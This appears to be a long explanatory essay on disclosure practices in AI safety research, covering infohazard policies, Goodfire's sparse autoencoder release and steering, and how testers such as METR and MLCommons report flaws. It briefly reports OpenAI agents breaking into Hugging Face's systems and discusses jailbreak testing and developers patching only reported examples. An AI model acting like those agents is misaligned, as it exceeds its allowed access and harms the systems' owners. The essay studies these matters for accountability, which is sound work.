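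The standard for secrecy also varies within the policy. A new project should start as secret if it could conceivably advance capabilities. But an attached list of example situations allows a researcher who sees only a very small chance of such an advance to discuss the idea without treating it as secret, as long as it also helps alignment. Nearly any interpretability project could conceivably advance capabilities, so whether one starts as secret depends largely on which standard the coordinator applies. In July 2022 Conjecture promised to write better guidelines after trying the policy for some months. The later version drops the promise and adds no guidelines.

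The founders reasonably replied that some leaks do little damage and others a great deal, and that it is usually hard to tell which in advance. A numerical threshold would be false precision if nobody can estimate the numbers. Caution at the start is also easy to reverse, since the team can release a secret project later. These are good reasons to start in secret, but they don't help a team decide when to end the secrecy. After six months, the researcher in the example knows much more about her result but still has no standard for deciding whether to release it.

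Some readers were more worried about delay. In the comments on Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, someone from Lightcone, the organisation that runs the LessWrong forum, disliked the requirement that every member agree and suggested letting one person decide. The commenter also expected outside reviewers to take months over something that should take days, and recommended asking them to commit to a deadline, such as a month. Because the coordinator could also become a bottleneck, the commenter proposed time limits for that role: the same day for questions about sharing private information, two days for adding somebody to a secret project and five working days for an opinion on changing the project's level. Another reader pointed out that a secret gets harder to release as more people learn it, because each of them gains a veto.

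### Work that nobody outside can see

Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. The imagined alarm might work only on the model that the researcher studied, or it might respond to unusual wording rather than falsehood. If she published it, other people could try it on their own models. Inside a secret project, only four colleagues could notice these flaws. Conjecture recognised part of this problem, since it listed questions from many people among the things that make alignment researchers more effective.

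Outsiders can't check Conjecture's motives for withholding research. The company limited its infohazard policy to capability risks, but it also had investors and products. If it had hidden a disappointing result and called it an infohazard, outsiders couldn't have distinguished it from a real one. One reader asked for a progress report after six months, but added that Conjecture might have trouble writing one without leaking something.

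Conjecture answered that publishing the policy made the company accountable, because people would know which promise it had broken. It could also add outsiders to the list for a secret project to look for errors. Both points help a little, but adding a critic requires the approval of the people whose work he will criticise, and a public promise works only if someone can find out that the company broke it. The team consults the outside reviewers only when it wants to publish, so no outsider reviews a decision to keep something secret.

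### Leap Labs and Anthropic

Leap Labs answered the capability objection with a general argument. It accepted that interpretability research might improve capabilities slightly but thought the safety benefit was larger. If this is true of nearly all the company's results, it can do without a secrecy system, which would be a considerable burden for a very small staff. But the general argument doesn't settle what to do with an unusual result. Most interpretability papers could be worth publishing even if a method that cuts training costs by a fifth is not. Leap Labs also had a commercial reason to find the argument convincing, because it planned to sell its engine.

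Anthropic reviews publications case by case. That would suit the imagined result better, because a reviewer could approve publishing the alarm but not the training method. Outsiders see only what is approved, though. They can infer from the 2025 release of the circuit tracing tools that Anthropic thought that work safe enough to share, but they can't tell what it withheld. Anthropic also trains frontier models, so it could keep a cheaper training method from competitors and still use it. For such a company, secrecy slows the spread of a capability but not necessarily its use, and also brings a commercial advantage.

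### Navaie's disclosure ladder

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a middle course between publishing everything and publishing nothing. He separates the evidence for a claim from the details that would help someone build a more capable system. He compares this to the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols, analysis plans and reports of side effects, but not how they make the drug. His "disclosure ladder" has four levels and covers commercial secrets as well as infohazards. The right-hand column applies the ladder to the imagined result.

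| Level | What the researchers release | The imagined result |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data where the law allows, the evaluation pipeline, overall results and a summary of known uncertainties | The alarm, its test questions, and its rates of missed and false alarms |
| L1: public with redactions | The same material without capability-relevant prompts, weights or attack details, plus a recorded reason for the cuts | A paper on the alarm that leaves out when the model learns the features |
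| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material for vetted outsiders, on agreed terms | The training code, for two replicators who promise not to pass it on |
| L3: delayed release | A public notice now that the material exists and why it is restricted, and the material itself once the risk falls or protections exist | A notice about an unpublished training method, with a date for reconsidering it |

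A team can assign different levels to different parts of its work, so the researcher could publish the alarm at L0 or L1 and place the training method at L2 or L3. She could still get full marks for transparency under Navaie's scoring system if she listed what she had withheld, gave her reasons, explained who could get access and how, and set a condition for reviewing the decision.

A company will sometimes be unable to publish its evidence without revealing its method. A drug company can report how patients fared without explaining how it made the pills, but in AI research the code that produces the evidence may be what the company wants to protect. If the alarm worked only on models trained with the new method, nobody could test it without the method, and readers of a public paper would have to take the main claim on trust. L2 would then be the best available level, because a few outsiders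 could at least run the test.

Navaie also specifies who decides. For each restriction, a committee meets that includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected with the study and an outside expert. A company may use its internal safety team in place of the expert if the knowledge is proprietary, but any claim that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures still needs a named outside reviewer. The committee must write down

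- who could misuse the material, how and on what scale;
- how likely and how serious the harm is;
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it;
- which level applies; and
- when to review the decision.

If any of these is missing, the committee may refuse the restriction. Its members sign a public log entry that gives the level, the kinds of material withheld and the review date. Anyone may challenge the restriction, the choice of committee members or a failure to lift the restriction on time. A new committee hears the challenge, and at least half its members must have had no part in the first decision.

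These are better answers to the two objections than Conjecture gave. The committee has to consider specific questions, though answering them still takes judgement, and outsiders can see that a restriction exists and contest it. A team following Navaie also needs permission to withhold research, whereas a Conjecture team needed permission to publish it. However, Navaie's questions are about misuse and are poorly suited to commercial secrets. A company that wanted to protect its sales would have little to write under "who could misuse the material", and Navaie does not ask it to weigh the commercial loss against the public benefit.

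Navaie and Conjecture disagree most sharply about whether revealing that a secret exists is itself dangerous. Navaie thinks a company can announce a restriction and its basic rationale without defeating the purpose. Conjecture thought even interest in a known technique could be worth hiding. In the imagined case, competitors who read the notice "training method withheld" would learn that an improvement exists and that a study of false statements led to it. A vaguer notice would reveal less but make the decision harder to challenge. Neither offers evidence about how often such hints lead other people to a discovery, so it's hard to say who is right.

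### Who would enforce the ladder

Nobody enforces it. Navaie expects few companies to adopt it alone, because they would pay for committees, paperwork and outside checks while their competitors did not. He suggests that conferences and journals could require compliance before accepting papers that make important safety claims. Funders could spend 5 to 10 percent of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent results. Regulators could write similar requirements into codes of practice and government purchasing rules.

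Navaie wants venues and funders to check a random sample of the promised material and choose some major claims by lottery for independent verification. This is meant to discourage companies from merely filling in the forms. Researchers would also have to disclose any access to models or data that a replicator would lack. He acknowledges that a rich organisation could still produce convincing but empty paperwork, and he describes the whole code as a proposal that still needs testing.

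Each of these enforcers would miss some small companies. A conference can't enforce rules on a company that publishes forum posts instead of papers, or on a project so secret that the company never submits a paper about it. A philanthropic funder can set conditions for a grant to Apollo Research, but Conjecture's commercial investors had no obvious reason to demand a public log. Customers might have more influence. A developer that wanted to buy the imagined alarm could refuse to rely on it until an outsider the developer chose had seen the withheld material.

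## What a release contains and how long it stays usable

On 10 January 2025 Goodfire released two sparse autoencoders (SAEs), one for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and one for Llama 3.3 70B. Anyone could download the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. But the weights number the features without naming them, so users can't tell from the file what each feature responds to. Goodfire supplied the names through Ember, a tool on its own servers, and stopped supporting Ember's SAE service about a year later.

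### How the SAEs work

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. In Llama 3.3 70B, the list has 8,192 numbers. Many interpretability researchers have believed that a model stores more concepts than an activation has numbers, so that the concepts overlap and a single number means little by itself. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate the concepts by converting the activation into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero.

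The equations appear in Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, which accompanied a demonstration on Llama 3 8B in September 2024. The 2025 SAEs broadly followed the same method. The encoder turns an activation x into a sparse code h:

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a table of learned numbers with one row for each feature. Multiplying it by x gives each feature a score, b_enc shifts the scores up or down, and ReLU replaces every negative score with zero. The scores that remain are the strengths of the active features. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

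x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results, along with a constant b_dec. The total, x̂, is an approximation of x. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + β‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one, so it penalises inaccuracy. The second term contains ‖h‖₁, the sum of the feature strengths, so it penalises using many features. The number β sets the balance between the two terms.

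Suppose x is (3, 0.2), β is 0.5, and two features point along the first and second coordinates. Using both features rebuilds x exactly, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6. Dropping the weaker feature adds a squared error of 0.04 but cuts the penalty to 1.5, for a loss of 1.54. Because this loss is lower, training favors the shorter description even though it is slightly wrong.

The penalty is the same for two copies of a feature at half strength as for one copy at full strength, so the loss doesn't discourage duplicates. Goodfire often found these duplicates, or "echo" features. Strengthening one was usually enough to encourage a behaviour, but the team frequently had to suppress several to prevent a behaviour.

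Goodfire tracked two measures of quality during training. Average L0 is the mean number of active features per token. Fidelity compares the model's prediction error when nobody interferes with it (l), when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation (l_SAE), and when zeros replace it (l_ablated):

fidelity = (l_SAE − l) / (l_ablated − l)

With this formula, a perfect SAE scores 0 and one that is no better than zeros scores 1, so a lower fidelity score is better, despite the name. For example, if the three errors were 2.0, 2.1 and 7.0, the SAE would score 0.02.

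To steer the model, Goodfire changes some of the strengths in h to get a new code h̃, then runs the decoder again. It also adds back ε, the part of x that the SAE failed to reproduce, so that the edit leaves everything the SAE missed as it was. Because ε = x − x̂, the new activation simplifies to

x̃ = W_dec h̃ + b_dec + ε = x + W_dec(h̃ − h)

Raising one feature's strength by 2 adds twice that feature's direction to the activation. The model's remaining layers then process the altered activation.

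### Goodfire's choices

Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* gives each SAE's main settings. The SAE for the 8B model covers layer 19 of 32 and averages 91 active features per token. The one for the 70B model covers layer 50 of 80 and averages 121.

The announcement doesn't give the total number of features, but readers can estimate it from the file size. Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, the Hugging Face repository for the larger SAE, contains 4.3 gigabytes of weights stored as 32-bit numbers. An encoder and decoder for 65,536 features, eight times the length of the activation, would take up almost exactly that much space. If that estimate is right, fewer than 0.2 percent of the features are active on a typical token.

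Goodfire trained both SAEs on activations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of about a million real conversations with language models. In its 2024 work it had also tried web text and broader mixtures of data. The mixtures produced more varied features, but also far more "dead" features, which never became active. The researchers found the live ones less useful for steering. They guessed that a feature becomes understandable before it is trained enough to steer well, so spreading the same amount of data over more topics leaves each feature undertrained. They also suspected that much of what controls a chat model's style sits on the special tokens that separate the speakers, which web text lacks. They described these results as impressions and conjectures and published no figures comparing the datasets.

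Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes a conflict between two uses of SAEs. Steering works better with narrower, sparser SAEs near the middle of a model, while detecting a topic or behaviour probably works better with broader ones, placed early or late depending on the task. The released SAEs suit steering, so if they detect deception poorly, that may be weak evidence about whether SAEs in general can detect it. Goodfire's release also covers only one layer per model, so it can't show how a concept develops from layer to layer. Google DeepMind's release for Gemma 3 covers every layer.

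### Labels and steering scores

Goodfire named each feature by collecting passages that activated it, some weakly and some strongly, and asking Claude, Anthropic's language model, what they had in common. Goodfire then tested the label by asking a language model to match it to the right passage out of four, where one activated the feature and the other three belonged to features with similar labels. It ran this test ten times for each feature. Random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time.

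The test measures how well a label predicts when a feature is active, but a user who wants to steer also needs to know what strengthening the feature does. Goodfire found that some features steered reliably while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Claude also had trouble labeling many of the most influential features. These are often active on punctuation or special tokens, and Claude tended to label them as being about the punctuation.

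To test steering, Goodfire gave the model greetings, creative writing tasks and factual questions while strengthening features for behaviours such as melancholy, anxiety or talking like a pirate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each answer from 0 to 10 for coherence and relevance.

Goodfire published an example of a weakness in this kind of scoring. It asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while gradually strengthening a pirate feature, and Claude rated the answers from 0 to 100. At a strength of 0.4, the model used a few pirate expressions. At about 0.5, its style changed completely and the score rose sharply. At 0.6, most of the facts were still right, apart from the galaxy's size. At 1, many were wrong and the model gave measurements in nautical units such as knots. At 1.4, every factual claim was false, but the score was still high.

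Goodfire had asked Claude to judge whether an answer was coherent and sounded like a pirate, so false statements didn't necessarily lower the score. A customer who chose the steering strength for high scores could easily end up with a model that gets everything wrong. Goodfire disclosed the problem, suggested a separate check for accuracy, and warned that there might be other flaws it hadn't found. The disclosure is useful to readers, but the flaw weakens the evidence for the company's other steering results, which relied on similar scores.

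### The features Goodfire removed

Before the release, Goodfire removed about 30 percent of the features from the SAE for the 8B model and 3.5 percent from the one for the 70B model. These figures combine harmful and dead features, so it is unclear which kind accounts for the larger share removed from the 8B model's SAE. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which the SAEs had learned from conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Goodfire said it also filtered features related to explicit material and malicious behaviour. Safety researchers could request the removed features by email. Goodfire said it would evaluate requests carefully, but it published no criteria or deadline for its decisions.

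The filter does little to stop a determined person, because the Llama models can be downloaded. Anyone with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing requests, or find a steering direction without a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the simplest method for finding one, which is to run the model on many texts about a subject and average the activations. This method would also work for harmful subjects such as violence.

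Another option is to train a new SAE without a filter. One group trained an SAE for a related model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using the same layer number and dataset as Goodfire. It had an average of 93 active features. On its Hugging Face page, the group thanks Goodfire and Anthropic for their earlier work and a cloud company for donating the computing power.

The filter made more sense on Ember, where Goodfire ran the model and also screened users' inputs and the model's outputs. There it stopped casual users from searching for a violent feature and amplifying it. Goodfire didn't believe that the open, downloadable SAEs for these models meaningfully affected the risks of biological weapons or mass persuasion, because the models weren't capable enough.

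Removing features from a release mainly hinders people who study harmful behaviour. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Llama distinguishes a user who is planning a crime from one who is writing a crime novel. She searches the released features and finds none for the first case. Perhaps the model doesn't make the distinction, or the SAE never learned it, or Goodfire removed the feature. She can't tell which without seeing the full set. If Goodfire did remove it, the concept is part of the error term ε, which steering deliberately leaves unchanged, so she can't use the SAE to switch the concept off either. A monitor built from the same features would have gaps in the area where a customer might most want warnings.

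A list of the removed index numbers, marking each feature as dead or harmful, would have solved part of her problem without releasing the features. She may be able to reconstruct some of that information. If the larger SAE began with 65,536 features, deleting 3.5 percent of them would have shrunk the file to about 4.1 gigabytes. The file is 4.3 gigabytes, so it may instead contain blank entries in place of the removed features, which she could count but not identify.

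### What was published

Besides the weights, the repository for the 70B model holds a 480-byte configuration file, a short description called a model card, and a small housekeeping file. The model card links to a notebook with instructions for loading the SAE. In the card, Goodfire also names the training dataset and states that users must accept Meta's Llama 3.3 licence. The table covers both SAEs.

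| Part of the work | What Goodfire released | What outsiders can't check as a result |
|---|---|---|
| SAE weights | All except the removed features | Which concepts the SAEs learned before filtering |
| Training data | The name of a public dataset | Whether Goodfire left out or reordered any of it |
| Training code | The equations, but no code | Whether chat data really worked better than mixtures, and how much depended on tuning β |
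| Steering tests | A description and a few examples | Whether steering worked as well on the other prompts |
| Feature labels | Access through Ember | How often the labels were right, once Ember's support ended |
| Removed features | Access on request | How many were harmful and how many were dead |

An omission matters less when outsiders can use the released weights to fill it in. Goodfire reported no fidelity figures for the two SAEs, but anyone with enough computing power can calculate them by running the weights on a set of conversations, and can check the average of 121 active features the same way. The claim that the SAEs were "state-of-the-art" is harder to assess because the announcement didn't compare them with anything else. An outsider could write new steering prompts and run a comparison, but Goodfire could attribute disappointing results to the difference in prompts.

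Goodfire released its own weights under Meta's licence, which it also required users to follow for the Llama models. The group that trained the DeepSeek SAE released its weights under the permissive Apache licence and told users that Meta's terms applied to the underlying model. Goodfire used the MIT licence for a later SAE, *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, whose underlying model isn't subject to Meta's restrictions. For a company that wants to build on an SAE, the choice of licence could matter more than the training method.

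### What happened to Ember

Goodfire launched Ember on 23 December 2024, promised to release the SAEs behind it within weeks, and did so 18 days later. Ember let people search for features by description, or type an instruction such as "be funny" and have the tool choose the features and their strengths. They could also set rules, such as stopping an answer when a certain feature became too strong. In one demonstration, Goodfire used three features to classify the sentiment of financial texts with 75 percent accuracy. Early users included Apollo Research, the Japanese technology company Rakuten, and Haize Labs, which tests AI models for weaknesses.

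In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to its research posts that it had deprecated the SAE demonstration and the API, which let other people's programs use Ember. Deprecating a tool means withdrawing support for it, often some time before switching it off. The notice doesn't include a reason or a shutdown date.

In September 2026, people could still download the software for connecting to Ember, but it can't search or steer anything by itself. The package is only about 38 kilobytes and, as Goodfire's *Quickstart* guide shows, sends every request to Goodfire's servers. Work by outsiders depended on the same servers. Daniel Tan's package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, connected Ember to Inspect, the British government's evaluation framework. A test written with that package won't run without a working Ember service unless it is rewritten.

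A user who saved a steered model from Ember may be able to recover it. The saved file lists each feature's index number, label and strength. In the guide's example, the feature labelled "The assistant should roleplay as a pirate" has index 33,234 and strength 0.9. If the numbering matches the released weights, the user can find the feature's direction in them and add it to the activation. How much to add is less certain because Ember used its own scale for strengths, so the user would probably have to try several values and read the model's answers.

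The weights have lasted much better. Goodfire still had both SAEs on its Hugging Face page in September 2026, though it had not updated them since 11 January 2025, the day after the announcement. They need little maintenance because the Llama models they describe don't change. The instructions are out of date, however. In August 2026, the card for the smaller SAE still referred readers to Ember for the labels. Hugging Face counted 58 downloads of that SAE in the previous month, so it still had a few users.

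### New labels from Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia, which also hosts tools from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, added Goodfire's larger SAE in November 2025, about three months before the deprecation notice. According to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, it did so "by popular demand" and in time for researchers to run extra experiments for reviewers at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Users can look up features, see which are active on their own text, and steer the model. They can send up to four prompts at a time, of up to 256 tokens each. Neuronpedia was still hosting the SAE in July 2026.

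Neuronpedia generated its own labels instead of copying Goodfire's. It used a small Google model to label feature 45,057 "Capacity, Highest, Lowest", for example, and has left some features, such as number 978, unlabeled. A researcher who relied on Goodfire's name for a feature may find a different one on Neuronpedia, or none. The quickstart guide gives index numbers for only six labels, two of them identical, so there is little to compare between the two sets.

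Neuronpedia could do this because Goodfire had released the weights. If Goodfire had offered only the hosted tool, Neuronpedia would have had to train a new SAE, with different features under different numbers, and nobody could have continued an experiment that began on Ember. Neuronpedia is also a hosted service and could close, but anyone can download its labels and other data, so another site could replace it more easily than it replaced Goodfire's tool.

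### Whether researchers still want SAEs

Released files can remain available after people lose interest in them. According to Astral Codex Ten, enthusiasm for feature maps faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams got different maps of the same model, features turned out to be vaguer than their labels, and simpler methods generally did as well at practical tasks such as lie detection. Opinion may be shifting again, at least about steering, since *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple alternatives.

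Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, raised a more basic challenge in an October 2026 essay, which argued that a model's individual neurons are much easier to understand than most people in the field had believed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes one of his examples, a neuron in an image model that responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata concluded that the neuron detects pointed shapes, although it had looked like evidence that models pack unrelated concepts together. He also examined a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and judged that about 70 percent had one main meaning. In 2023 he had been able to interpret only 1.7 percent of that model's neurons.

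thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, called the work solid but warned that the old and new percentages don't measure the same thing. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worried that researchers might understand part of what a neuron does and still miss how it acts in combination with others.

If Cammarata is right, one of the original reasons for training SAEs is weaker than Goodfire thought in 2024. The Llama SAEs would still have some use, because they describe the running total that each layer passes to the next, while his essay is about neurons inside the layers. But a researcher starting a new project might reasonably begin with the neurons.

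### Silico and the later releases

By May 2026 Goodfire was offering early access to a new paid product, Silico. Ember's users had mostly worked with Meta's models, but Silico is for organisations that train or adapt their own. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises an AI agent that plans and runs interpretability experiments, along with tools for finding faults in a model and changing what it learns. Some safety researchers dispute the use of interpretability to change what a model learns.

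Enterprise customers pay $1,000 per user per month for Silico, according to *Thinking in Silico*, an August 2026 interview with Goodfire's technical chief, Dan Balsam, on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. A group of five would pay $60,000 a year, far less than Goodfire's custom research projects, which can cost millions of dollars. Goodfire planned special prices and grants for safety researchers. The analyst firm Verdantix reports that individual researchers can download a Mac version and that companies can run Silico on their own systems. Local copies could protect users from a sudden loss of access better than Ember did, depending on whether the software works without Goodfire's servers and on what the contract allows. For the hosted services, Goodfire's *Master Services Agreement* makes each customer's order form part of the contract, so terms may differ between customers.

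Silico also makes it harder for outsiders to check published work. If a customer uses it to find a fault in a model and writes a paper about the fault, readers without a subscription can repeat the experiment only if the authors release enough code and data to do so without Silico. Free access for safety researchers would help, but the company that sells the tool would still decide who can check the result.

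Goodfire kept releasing things after January 2025. It published SAEs for DeepSeek-R1 in April and an image generator in May, files for the DNA model Evo 2 in June, and an SAE for one of OpenAI's open models in August. Following the earlier pattern, *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* introduced the image SAE and a hosted drawing tool built on it on the same day. But in September 2026, the only item newer than August 2025 on the company's Hugging Face page was a dataset that staff had added a few weeks earlier.

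This looks like the decline in openness that the release rule predicts for a company with a growing product, but the evidence isn't strong. The page leaves out any code that Goodfire published on other sites, and the company kept publishing research throughout the period. Its researchers were also moving to other methods, so they may have had fewer SAEs to release.

### What a buyer could change

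If a larger company had bought Goodfire soon after the Llama release, researchers who had already downloaded the weights could have kept using them under the same licence. But the new owner could have deleted the Hugging Face pages, and newcomers would then have needed to get a copy from someone else. It could also have closed Ember at any time, ignored requests for the removed features, and kept all later SAEs private.

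A permissive licence gives users more protection. If a company has released a complete testing tool under the MIT or Apache licence, other people can copy and maintain the last open version, even if the company is later sold and the new owner makes the next version proprietary. Someone still needs the time and skill to maintain it. Security tools in particular lose value quickly without maintenance, because attackers keep finding new methods.

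A large developer that buys a testing company has good reason to maintain the tool for its own models. Its competitors may hesitate to send confidential prompts to a version hosted by a rival, but they could safely run an open version on their own computers. The new owner might therefore keep the code open to retain those users, or it might not want to help them.

Researchers could measure the effect of acquisitions by comparing a tool's licence, how often new versions appear and how long its developers take to fix reported faults before and after a sale. They would also need to look at similar tools whose makers stayed independent, since those can lose support too. Goodfire, for example, stopped updating its Llama SAEs after one day and withdrew support for the API 13 months later, without being bought. If a larger company had acquired it in early 2025, many people would probably have blamed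 the sale.

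## Disclosure when the subject is a customer, partner or funder

A company that tests AI models usually depends on the models' developers, who provide access to unreleased models and often pay for the work. The resulting report may embarrass them. Irregular, for example, has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. If those four paid similar amounts and made up most of its business, offending one of them could cost it nearly a quarter of its income.

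Irregular's investors also have a stake in its good relations with developers. Sequoia Capital, which helped lead the company's 2025 funding round, praised the "unprecedented access" that Irregular got by working inside leading developers, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. If a developer withdrew that access, the investors would lose part of what they paid for.

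A tester that refuses payment from developers depends on them less, but it still needs access to their models. METR, a non-profit testing group funded by donations, says on its *Featured Research* page that it takes no compensation for assessing risks, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing any that remain in the reports they affect. In an August 2026 report on an incident at OpenAI, METR's researchers disclosed that a harsh account might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future. They wrote that this concern had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stood by their conclusions.

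### What an access agreement can settle

The developer and the tester can agree in advance which models and questions the tester will study, who will see a draft, and what will stay confidential. This is easier before anyone knows the results, because after a bad result the developer has a reason to ask for delay and the tester has little to bargain with.

If the developer may only comment on a draft, the tester decides what to change, but a developer with the right to approve the draft can remove a finding. Even a right to comment can let the developer delay publication unless there is a deadline. The tester should also be allowed to describe the agreement's terms, because otherwise readers can't tell how much control the developer had.

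After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate from its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, sets out the main terms of the arrangement.

| Matter | Arrangement between METR and OpenAI |
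|---|---|
| Scope | Seven questions about events from 26 June to 13 July; OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope |
| Access | Six days at OpenAI's offices, about 1,300 transcripts, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted |
| Payment | No fee, but roughly $400,000 of free model use |
| Draft | OpenAI gave comments, and METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone |
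| Cuts | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, except a general description of the scope and terms |

METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. METR also stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they at least know what the investigators thought of the cuts.

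METR's access improved over time. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. In its first draft, METR questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, and in its second it noted gaps, so OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied more transcripts. A tester that describes the limits of its evidence in a draft gives the developer a reason to fix them before publication.

Some readers thought the arrangement still gave OpenAI too much control. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the forum version of the report, one argued that nobody should call it independent, because OpenAI could cut text and decline to invite METR again. Another objected that the dates in scope ended before the agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that the investigators couldn't run the model responsible for about 95 percent of the activity. A third said the report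 was limited but much better than having only OpenAI's account. The limits on scope seem more serious than the cuts, because METR could warn readers about a missing passage but had no findings on questions it wasn't allowed to investigate.

METR has given developers similar control before. According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's announcement, METR wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies, and the companies could then approve the non-public evidence. Within METR, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename, according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Conjecture's secrecy levels were meant to stop dangerous ideas from spreading, but METR's also cover matters such as which developer it is working with and when.

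An evaluator can also limit a developer's control over what readers learn by publishing its own analysis, as Apollo Research did for GPT-5. Readers can compare Apollo's longer analysis with OpenAI's system card and see what OpenAI left out, although they still can't see what both organizations agreed to omit.

An agreement should also say what happens if the tester later discovers a fault in its work. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that most contracts cover a single test and overlook the equipment shared by many customers' tests. A customer should be able to ask, months afterwards, whether its test ran on a faulty setup. To answer, the tester needs a record of the version and settings it used for each test.

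### Coordinated disclosure step by step

Contracts cover only testers that a developer has invited. For uninvited testers, the computer security field has developed coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells the owner of a flawed system first and publishes later. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) contrasts this with full disclosure, where the researcher publishes everything at once and attackers may use the flaw before anyone has fixed it. The paper also argues against permanent secrecy, because hiding a flaw doesn't stop someone else from finding it, and other designers can't learn from mistakes kept secret.

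Suppose a small company finds that a developer's chatbot sometimes gives dangerous instructions it is supposed to refuse to give. The company would take four steps.

1. Confirm the flaw. The company repeats the test in new sessions, records the model's version and settings, and counts how often the failure occurs. It also checks that its own software isn't the cause.
2. Notify the developer. It privately sends enough detail for the developer to reproduce the problem, and proposes a publication date.
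3. Wait for a fix. Ninety days is a common limit for ordinary software, though the two sides can agree on more or less. The company tests the fix when it arrives.
4. Publish. The company describes the flaw, the versions affected, the dates and the fix, and leaves out details that would mainly help attackers.

This works best when the flaw is in one company's code and an update removes it completely. A flaw in an AI model often affects several developers, because a prompt that defeats one model may work on others. If the tester tells only its customer, the customer gets a head start over its competitors. If it tells every developer, more people can leak the details, and the first developer to publish exposes the rest.

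Nobody can centrally update the copies of an open-weights model that people have already downloaded, so delaying disclosure may do little to protect their users.

Even a successful fix may be partial. Suppose the chatbot gives the dangerous answer in 20 percent of attempts, and the developer reduces this to 2 percent. Before the fix, someone who tried ten times had an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8^10). After it, they would need about 100 tries for nearly the same chance (1 − 0.98^100, or 87 percent). This makes misuse slower and easier to notice, but the tester and the developer could reasonably disagree about whether the fix is good enough for the finding to be published.

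The developer might also train the model to recognise the reported examples without correcting the underlying weakness. The tester can check for this by withholding some examples and trying them on the new version. The tester would have to tell the developer that it was withholding examples, or the developer might think the report was complete.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed three changes in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow rules of conduct. Developers would run broad disclosure programmes that protect researchers from legal action. Shared infrastructure would send each report to everyone affected, which would help when a flaw spans many models. Testers would still have to decide how long to wait before publishing when only some of the affected developers have a fix.

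The legal protection matters because much of this research may break a developer's rules. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find and disclose flaws. Developers have also targeted researchers over their work and told some to remove parts of their findings. Hall and colleagues rely on earlier studies and individual cases, so they can't say how often this happens. Security researchers faced similar hostility in earlier decades. Many software companies now pay for reports of flaws, though some of these programmes' terms still restrict research.

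A small company that tests a developer's model under contract has permission to do so, but it may lose a customer if it publishes criticism. Without a contract, it can criticise more freely, but its testing may break the developer's terms of service, and it has less money for lawyers than the developer does.

### Public results and restricted evidence

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops shared benchmarks, faced a different disclosure problem in 2026. Its new benchmark measures how well AI models keep to their safety rules when users try to get around them. Publishing the exact prompts would help people misuse the models and let developers train on the test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the consortium divided the material.

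| Published | Kept for authorised auditors and researchers |
|---|---|
| An overall grade for each model and the change in its safety under attack | Each model's results for particular hazards or types of attack |
| Results for each hazard and type of attack, averaged across models | The specific attacks, prompts and code |
| The scoring rules and the measured error rates of the automated judges | The judges' instructions, settings and component models |

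The benchmark covered eight open-weights models and eleven hazards, such as violent crime and privacy violations. On average, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 percent with ordinary prompts to 18.65 percent under attack. These figures are public, but checking them properly requires the restricted records.

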